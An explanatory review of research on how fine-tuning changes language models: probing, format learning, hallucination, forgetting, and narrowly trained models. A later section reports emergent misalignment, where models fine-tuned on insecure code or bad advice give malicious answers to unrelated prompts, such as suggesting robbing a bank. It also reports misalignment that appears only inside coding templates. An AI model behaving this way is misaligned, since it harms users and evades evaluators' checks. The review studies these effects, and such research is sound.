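One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The candidate answers for Gemma included two correct ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, probably because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Ranking the answers by probability put the correct answer first in three of the eight pairs, so K was 3/8. A linear probe applied to Gemma's internal vector for the question and each answer together ranked all eight pairs correctly.

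Across the three models, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the K of the best method using only the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one.

The probe was given each candidate answer, so it measured whether the model's state distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one. That is easier than recalling the answer unaided, but a multiple-choice question also supplies the candidates. A model that would never produce "Volvo Buses" on its own might still choose it from a list once fine-tuning had made its output depend on the right internal signal. A gain beyond the text score therefore doesn't prove that the model learned new facts. The gain might not come from remapping either, since the base model was about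 to choose BMW.

### Known facts under new labels

An experiment in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* comes close to testing whether an answer the model already has carries over to an arbitrary new word. Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that models had already learned, such as which continent a place is on, and gave each answer an animal name. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". The training sentences described the emblems of places in an invented novel, such as the crab for Italy, and never mentioned continents. The researchers then asked the models for the emblems of places that were not in the training data, such as Munich.

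The experiment used 70 relations and 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, with all the weights trained for 20 epochs. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but its performance on new places or people depended strongly on the relation.

The best predictor of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new names was how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer from the base model's vector for the name, such as "Europe" from the vector for "Munich". Within each model, the probe's accuracy correlated with the fine-tuned model's accuracy at 0.87 to 0.92 across relations, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for how well the base model recalled the original answers. The probe's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for recall, the number of answers and training examples, and how common the names were.

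Recall predicted success less well than the probe did. If fine-tuning had simply replaced the base model's final answer with an animal, recall should have done at least as well. The results look more like a new mapping from the representation of the name to the new word, which can use old knowledge without first producing the old answer.

The errors support the same conclusion. Mehri and Schütze translated each wrong animal back into the original answer it stood for. Of these errors, 21.5% were among the probe's top three answers, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the errors among the names. Only 11.5% were among the base model's top three, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. The base model's mistakes therefore carried over only weakly, whereas they would carry over question by question if fine-tuning purely remapped answers.

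This is a harder test than the quiz with "river" and "candle", because the prompt contains no question about continents, so there was no particular need for the model to compute "Europe" before printing "crab". The quiz includes the original question and the options, which should make the old answer available when the model needs a new word. Still, the experiment makes it risky to assume that a fact will transfer to a new code just because the model can state it.

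### Facts the model doesn't have

If a model can't already answer a training question, it can fit the example only by memorising something. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured how training on such questions affects Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the base model each question with ten different sets of solved examples, collecting 17 answers per set. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data.

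The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on test questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown examples hardly mattered, and removing them gave almost the same accuracy. With more training the model learned them too, and its answers to other questions got worse. The researchers fitted this equation, where "share" means the share of the whole training set:

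test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

If half the training set is unknown and the model learns all of it, the last term lowers predicted accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy with a half-unknown training set fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs. When every training fact was unknown, accuracy on facts that the base model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8%. Learning new facts encourages hallucination in the sense that the model gives wrong answers to questions it could previously answer. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" in the half-unknown set removed most of this effect.

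Some known facts were more useful as training data than others. Training on facts that the base model always got right gave 40.5% accuracy overall, while training on facts that it got right with only some prompts gave 43.6%. On test questions about facts of the second kind, the accuracies were 60.1% and 69.9%. Both training sets had the same format and contained few or no new facts, so the extra gain must have come from better use of uncertain knowledge, rather than from format or new facts.

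Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) separated learning the format from learning facts more directly in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other known facts. The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, in percent.

| Weights trained | Unknown training facts learned | Known training facts | Other known facts |
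|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All, with only known facts in the data | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

When only the attention weights were trainable, the model learned the required answer format but almost none of the 8,000 new facts. This is good evidence that format and facts can be learned separately in practice. A different learning rate or longer training might still store some facts in the attention weights.

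When Kaplan and colleagues trained all the weights, the model learned the format within one or two epochs. Its accuracy on the other known facts peaked at 93% then, and fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. The loss depended on what the new facts were about. The researchers invented up to a million places and assigned them to real countries. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on a million invented places with names that sounded like real cities, such as "Bergadena", but by at most 4 points when random identifiers replaced the names.

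Their explanation uses the outer-product update from the toy example, but with input vectors that overlap. In a simplified model, a training step on one new place changes the output for a real place by

η(u − ū)(k · k′)

Here k and k′ are the vectors for the new and the real place, u is the output direction of the new place's country, ū is the average output direction of the model's current prediction, and η is the learning rate. If "Bergadena" and "Milan" have similar vectors, k · k′ is large, and teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece.

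The inside of the model changed even during the format phase. In the experiments with invented places, the vectors for known places at layer 14 moved by about 5% (one minus the cosine similarity) within the first epoch, whichever kind of name the researchers used. That change is small enough that the old answers could easily have remained readable, but strictly speaking f is no longer the same.

Other work from 2026 tries to avoid teaching new facts during fine-tuning, or to make teaching them less harmful. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) calls fine-tuning a poor way to add new knowledge and proposes matching the training answers to facts the base model already has. *MixSD* (2026) aims to add facts, but uses training texts closer to what the model would produce itself.

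### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These experiments bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis, the broader claim that training after pretraining mainly teaches a model which format to use. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, when they found that fine-tuning a base model on 1,000 good examples could produce a competitive assistant. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more than 1,000 examples.

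Vergara-Browne and colleagues have given the hypothesis its strongest recent test, by replacing "knowledge" and "format" with a quantity one can estimate. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program might contain a compressed prompt, some training data or a set of small weight corrections. Nobody can compute the minimum program size, but any program that works gives an upper limit. The researchers tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and following instructions. For some of these tasks, a 151-kilobyte program, tiny compared with the model, was enough for strong performance.

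But a small program can contain knowledge as well as format. The sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia." takes 37 bytes, so 151 kilobytes could hold about 4,000 such facts, while a table that assigns four code words to four letters needs only a few dozen bytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained usually took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training (the further training that turns a base model into an assistant), far shorter programs reached the same performance. Post-training therefore made abilities much easier to use, which is compatible with the hypothesis but is much more than a change of style.

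Laubrock provides the strongest recent evidence against taking the remapping claim literally. Experiments with hybrids of base and fine-tuned layers showed that a change in a model's answers can come from its early layers. Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about whether a news text came from a human or an AI to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The added data improved the model's answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but made it tend to label human chat messages as AI and AI chat messages as human.

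A probe trained on the base model's vectors for news texts made the same kind of mistake on the chats as the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to answer from an internal signal that separates human from AI writing in news but is reversed in chats. The probes changed little at the positions of the text itself, so fine-tuning left the model's representation of the texts mostly intact and changed which part of it determined the answer.

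Post-training can also improve a model's judgment of whether a statement is true. Laubrock found that probes classified statements with and without a "not" as true or false almost perfectly in every model, while several base models answered poorly. Post-training corrected those answers by changing weights in the middle layers. This supports the idea that the knowledge comes from pretraining, but under the remapping hypothesis the models' choices should have stayed the same, and they changed.

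### When the format is all there is to learn

Whether multiple-choice training can add knowledge that helps on a test depends first on what the test questions share with the training questions. Learning that Canberra is the capital of Australia doesn't reveal the capital of Mongolia. In the 2024 experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, no fine-tuned model got more than 3.2% of the unknown test facts right. So if accuracy rises substantially on new questions about isolated facts, nearly all of the rise must come from the format or from better use of what the model already had. But training can also teach a method that carries over to new questions, such as a procedure for solving arithmetic problems. Training on SWAG evidently taught OLMo-1B something that helped with HellaSwag.

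The training set also matters, because each question that the base model gets wrong trains it to do more than remap answers it already computes. The results with PaLM and Qwen suggest that the model will learn most of these questions later than the rest, so a short run should teach mostly format. Removing them beforehand would eliminate the need to memorise new answers, though training could still change how the model weighs evidence it already has.

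A model has to learn content when it has no existing answer to remap, as with questions about an invented country, a company's private records or events after its pretraining ended, or questions that need a calculation the base model can't do. On such questions, a model that has learned only which word stands for which option will choose correctly among "river", "candle", "violin" and "pepper" about a quarter of the time.

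## Does remapping explain why narrow fine-tuning is easy and leaves other abilities intact?

Narrow fine-tuning means training a model on one kind of task, such as a quiz, a cipher or bad medical advice. It often needs few examples, and afterwards the model may seem unchanged on other tasks. These two observations need separate explanations, although remapping appears to explain both, since a small edit near the output should be quick to learn and should leave the rest of the model alone. An edit that is easy to learn can still make a model's answers worse everywhere, and a model can keep all its old skills even when a new one takes a lot of training.

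### How little a remapping has to specify

Suppose a model already picks one of four options and limits its output to four words. It then only has to learn which word goes with which option. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 assignments, so choosing one takes log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Memorising the answers to 1,000 unrelated four-option questions would take log₂ 4 = 2 bits for each, or 2,000 bits in total.

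The model also has to learn the words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, naming one token takes about 15.6 bits, so naming four in order takes about 62. That is still only as much information as 31 unknown answers at two bits each. An ideal learner that already knew the four words would need about four examples to match them to the options. Once it has seen the words for three options, it can infer the fourth, and if the right answers are evenly distributed, seeing three different options takes 1 + 4/3 + 2 ≈ 4.3 questions on average.

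Exceptions take many more bits to specify. If the base model gets 200 of 1,000 training questions wrong, specifying which 200 takes about 717 bits, and correcting each one takes another log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, for a total of roughly 1,030 bits. This fits the finding that PaLM and Qwen models learned a new format well before they memorised unknown facts.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues found something similar when they used short programs to adapt real models. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Without a program, none of the three base models they tested scored above 29.6%. The program is far too short to contain a method for solving such problems from scratch, so most of the method must come from the model.

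But a change that takes few bits to describe can be anywhere in the network, just as a low-rank correction can. The shortest useful programs were mostly compressed prompts, which change the model's input but not its weights. Training only the output layer of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 gave programs that were longer and less accurate than the best alternatives.

The same is true of an older result that people often cite for the shallowness of fine-tuning. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained only 200 numbers, z, and used a fixed random matrix P to spread them over the weights of a model called RoBERTa:

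new weights = old weights + Pz

"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" (Aghajanyan et al., 2020) reports an experiment that trained only 200 values and used a random projection to turn them into changes to all of RoBERTa's parameters. This achieved 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The paper calls the number of adjustable values a task needs its intrinsic dimension, and found that it tended to be lower in larger models. But a random projection spreads the change through the whole network, so the result doesn't show that the last layers matter more than any others.

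### Why a few bits can take many examples

Gradient descent is not an ideal learner. Choosing which of two arbitrary words means "yes" takes one bit, yet the older models that had to answer with "cat" and "dog" were often barely better than chance after 64 examples. The bit count leaves out how far the weights have to move and how strongly the model prefers its old words, which determine how many examples training needs. The program lengths have the same limitation, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues counted only the finished program, not the data and computation used to find it.

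To study what gradient descent learns first, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter mT5 XXL to answer "True" or "False" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. At several points in training, they compared the gradient with the gradient for shuffled labels, which leave only the format to learn. At the start, the two gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1. After 400 steps, the similarity had fallen to around 0.2. So the model first learned to print one of the two words, and mostly learned later which one was right. In the quiz, this would mean learning to print one of "river", "candle", "violin" and "pepper" before learning which option each word stands for.

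The model must also learn when to use the new words, but it can't learn this from the quiz because every training prompt is a quiz question. The rules "use these words in the quiz" and "always use these words" fit the data equally well. The mT5 model behaved more as if it had learned the second rule. After 300 steps, it answered "True" or "False" to 90% of trivia questions, even though the prompt included a solved example in the right format. After 500 steps, it gave one of these answers to more than 99% of requests to translate English into German.

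### How an output edit can damage other abilities

The mT5 model may still have been able to compute the answers to the trivia questions. A model can lose an ability in practice even when the computation behind it is intact, so an unchanged f doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities.

The toy example with four options shows how this happens. The matrix M adds the difference between "candle" and "B" to any state that contains the direction a_B, whichever prompt produced that state. If the same direction is active when a user asks which of four insurance plans to choose, the model will recommend "candle". If the state contains only 0.3 of a_B, M adds 0.3 of the difference, which may still be enough to change the output to "candle" in a text about power cuts, where that word was already likely.

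*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* describes an even simpler case.That 2026 paper treats a model as a mixture of an old skill and a new one:

q = β p_old + (1 − β) p_new

Supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone pushes q toward p_new, and the two match perfectly when β is zero. So training removes the old skill from the output even though p_old is still exactly right. Including some old examples in the training data prevents this. Real skills don't separate so neatly, but the example shows that a model can forget a skill without any change to what it has stored.

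Wang, Si and colleagues tested whether the damage to mT5 came from learning the task's format. They first froze the model and trained a short series of vectors placed before the prompt, which learned much of the format. Then they trained the model's own weights with those vectors in place, and removed them when testing the model on other tasks. The resulting model did about as well on the original task as an ordinarily fine-tuned one, and lost much less ability on the others. Asked to summarise a report about a motor race, the ordinary model wrote "True", while the other wrote that Lewis Hamilton had won the Italian Grand Prix. Much of the damage was therefore to the model's output habits, which are what fine-tuning would change if it worked by remapping.

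Little damage to other abilities is poor evidence for remapping. Fine-tuning could also rebuild the computation of an answer without harming other abilities, provided no other task uses the parts it changed.

### Small updates and small shifts in output

Narrow fine-tuning may do little damage to other abilities because it makes only small changes to the model. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning changed the weights much more than reinforcement learning in every layer, and proposed that these larger updates overwrite what earlier training had stored. A short run might also leave the model's representations intact, because in the small models built for study, they faded only long after the output had changed.

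Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the size of the update with other possible causes of losing earlier abilities. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with dozens of settings. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning, and others used reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier performance, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning had substantial losses on these benchmarks when they reached the same level on the new task.

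The best predictor of the losses was how far the model's outputs had moved on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives to output y after prompt x, and π(y | x) is the fine-tuned model's probability, the divergence for that prompt is

KL = Σ_y π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

This measure is large when the fine-tuned model has almost ruled out something the base model was likely to print. To compare predictors of forgetting carefully, the experiment used a small network that had learned to tell even digits from odd ones and to recognise items of clothing. The network was then trained further on the digits, and forgetting was measured by how much worse it became at recognising clothes. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained.

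| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, as defined above | 0.96 |
| KL divergence with the two models swapped | 0.93 |
| Change in activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

In the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels for the digit task would give the lowest divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depends more on the outputs the model is trained to produce than on the training method.

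This account makes an awkward prediction for the quiz. Suppose the base model prints "B" with a probability of 98%, and after fine-tuning the probability is 1%. If we group all other tokens together, the divergence is

0.98 ln(0.98/0.01) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.99) ≈ 4.4

If fine-tuning had instead raised the probability of the right letter from 80% to 90%, the divergence would be about 0.04. Learning the new words therefore shifts the output about 100 times as much as learning to answer better with the old letters. Taken literally, *RL's Razor* implies that training on the quiz should considerably damage other abilities, whereas remapping was meant to explain why it does little damage. But the language models in the study learned tasks with ordinary outputs, so the relationship may not hold for arbitrary code words.

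Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a larger shift in output should disrupt old knowledge. The relationship is also weaker in some other experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and drops in performance on other tasks, and some models with a larger divergence forgot no more than others. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the damage from supervised fine-tuning depends on the source of the examples. Examples from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, whose own outputs were presumably more similar to those examples.

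In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in the model's circuits. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, and gave one version further reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning. That version forgot less, although its outputs had moved further from the base model's. They measured this divergence on old tasks instead of the new one, so the result doesn't directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues.

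The base model's circuit for the science questions contained 297 attention heads. The circuit after supervised fine-tuning included 52% of them, and the one after reinforcement learning included 68%. In a comparison that followed the models over two epochs, the figures were 59% and 72.5%. But circuits this large would share many heads by chance. The supervised model's circuit contained 46% of all heads, so a random set of that size would include about 46% of the original circuit. The chance level for the reinforcement learning model is about 51%. If the method identifies circuits reliably, supervised fine-tuning preserved little of the original circuit, which is hard to reconcile with remapping. Alternatively, several different sets of heads might pass the same test.

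### What an average score can hide

Some models may seem undamaged only because the tests are too coarse. Accuracy on the quiz in its new format doesn't measure general ability, since a model that replied "candle" to every greeting could still get a perfect score.

Even a broad benchmark can miss a loss if the model gains as many right answers as it loses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts each question that changes from right to wrong, and subtracts the changes that guessing would produce. With k options, accuracy a before training and accuracy b after it, the expected share of such accidental losses is

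(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

A model could score 70% on 1,000 four-option questions both before and after fine-tuning and still have forgotten some answers. If every wrong answer was a guess, the 300 wrong answers imply another 100 lucky guesses, and 30% of those, or 30 answers, should go wrong by chance after fine-tuning. If 100 answers changed from right to wrong, the model probably forgot about 70.

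Losses of this kind can also go unnoticed during reinforcement learning. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) followed an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that handles images and text. Its accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems it had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. After the model had got a problem right on every attempt, later checks of that problem included at least one wrong attempt 21% of the time. Some of these errors are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all 16 attempts right in 44% of cases, and will probably make a mistake in the next 16. The steady rise in lost problems is harder to explain by chance.

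### Traces in unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports changes that ordinary tests would probably miss. The 2025 study covers 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, such as ones about baking cakes, and others had learned to give bad advice, express a fondness for cats or play a word-guessing game. The researchers gave each model and its original version the same 10,000 web texts, all unrelated to the training. They subtracted the original's middle-layer vectors from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences over all the texts.

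These averages contain information about the training, which they shouldn't if fine-tuning affected only the relevant prompts. Decoding the average difference for a model trained on cake recipes gave words such as "culinary", and adding the difference to the model's vectors made it write about baking. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received these clues and could also send five prompts to each model. It identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the clues did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

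The traces also affect the model's predictions. In three models, the researchers took the part of the fine-tuned state that pointed along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's value. Predictions of the fine-tuning texts got worse in all three. Predictions of unrelated text improved in a Qwen and a Llama model, which means the trace had made these predictions slightly worse. In a Gemma model, predictions of unrelated text got slightly worse, but this also happened when the researchers replaced the parts along other directions.

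The difference appears halfway through the network, on text that contains no question, which is evidence against the idea that narrow fine-tuning changes only a late step that acts on finished answers. It is weaker evidence against remapping in the quiz, because a constant shift can leave the four options as distinct as before. Also, none of the 33 models had learned only new words for old answers.

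The traces seem to come from training on texts that all share a theme. General chat training left little or no trace. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers the agents could at best name the broad topic. In the smallest Llama model, though, the added text also made the false facts harder to learn. Training on a quiz in which every answer is one of four words might well leave a trace too, because the quiz is so uniform.

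### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is the strongest evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. Betley and colleagues found that after OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained to write insecure code, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated this with four model families, including GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, and alignment scores fell in all four after training on insecure code. For comparison, each family also had a version trained in the same way on secure code.

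Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, but not after training them on correct advice. One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. As OpenAI researchers, they also had access to GPT-4o's internal activations. They used a sparse autoencoder to split its middle-layer vectors into 2.1 million features, and looked for those that had become more active after the training. One feature seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

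In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar tests on four open models. The models gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time after training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and less than 0.5% of the time after training on good advice about the same subjects. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62% without any harmful training. All the features that worked were in the middle layers, but the researchers didn't examine roughly the last third of the layers in any model, so their results don't rule out further changes near the output.

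These findings fit part of the remapping idea, since the features appear to come from pretraining and fine-tuning only makes them more active. That would also explain why the behaviour is easy to learn. Choosing a character the model already knows takes little information, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer. Reusing something this general makes training easy, but it could also make the effects broad, because a character affects answers on every subject.

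A defender of remapping could argue that these models still compute the right medical advice and that fine-tuning changed only whether they give it. Strengthening a feature doesn't test this, because the researchers measured the models' answers, not which advice the models internally represented as correct.

The persona explanation is in dispute. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of misalignment depends on how similar a prompt is to the training data. Using 822 prompts and 12 combinations of model and training set, they measured the distance in the base model between each prompt's middle-layer vector and the average vector of the training prompts. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. For three of the four training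 sets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may explain part of the pattern. Prompts that told a model to be evil did not produce this pattern consistently.

Li, Dai and colleagues also rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, which reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. They then removed a "misalignment direction" from an OLMo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the direction found in that model cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the one found in a version trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. So misalignment may not come from a single internal mechanism.

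Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before fine-tuning help predict its alignment scores afterwards, and that fine-tuning shifts the vectors for training prompts and unrelated prompts in partly overlapping ways. This resembles the matrix M, whose effect on other prompts depends on how much their vectors overlap with the ones it was meant for. On either account, the damage depends on how much different prompts have in common inside the model, which remapping doesn't predict.

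Researchers also disagree about how shallow the change is. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reversed the misalignment with about 200 harmless examples, which would suggest a change of output that is easy to undo. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered after only 40 examples of good financial advice and then resisted further attempts to misalign it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. Changes in the LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, also did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

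A model that seems to have recovered may also misbehave in other contexts. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the insecure code diluted with other training data. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions more often when the questions were placed inside coding templates. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason for the broad effects is still unresolved, and notes that scores change substantially when different judges grade the same answers. The usual scores also don't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of capability, so some answers that look malicious could result from that loss.

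### How the five predictions stand

The table compares the five predictions of remapping with the evidence. "Tested" means someone has checked the prediction by experiment on at least one task where the model had to change its output, though not necessarily on multiple-choice questions.

| Prediction | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the new format can't exceed the accuracy of the old choice | Partly tested | OLMo-1B's letters became more accurate than its earlier text choices on school science, but text scores can be too low |
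| Old mistakes carry over question by question | Partly tested | Mistakes carried over only weakly when models learned animal emblems for known facts, but those prompts didn't ask the original question |
| The new code works on subjects absent from training | Partly tested | Training on business questions changed the language of answers on other subjects, but involved no arbitrary code words |
| Training only the later layers is enough | Tested, mixed results | Two layers were enough to control the output language, while training the last block worked poorly for mathematics |
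| The old answer stays readable inside the model | Tested, mixed results | A reversed yes/no preference left the old one readable in Qwen's middle layers but not in Llama's; English words were readable before a model wrote them in cipher |

All five are still untested for multiple-choice questions with arbitrary words as answers. None of them concerns the model's other abilities, so a model could satisfy all five on the quiz and still reply to a greeting with an answer word such as "candle". Confirming them would help explain why the quiz is easy to learn, but not why learning it leaves other abilities intact.

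Tests of closed models can't settle the matter. If GPT-4.1 learned the quiz from 50 examples and did as well as before on every other benchmark, its outputs wouldn't show whether it was translating its old choice. Customers of a commercial fine-tuning service can compare mistakes before and after training and try the new code on other subjects, but they can't freeze the model's early layers or check whether "B" is still readable inside it.
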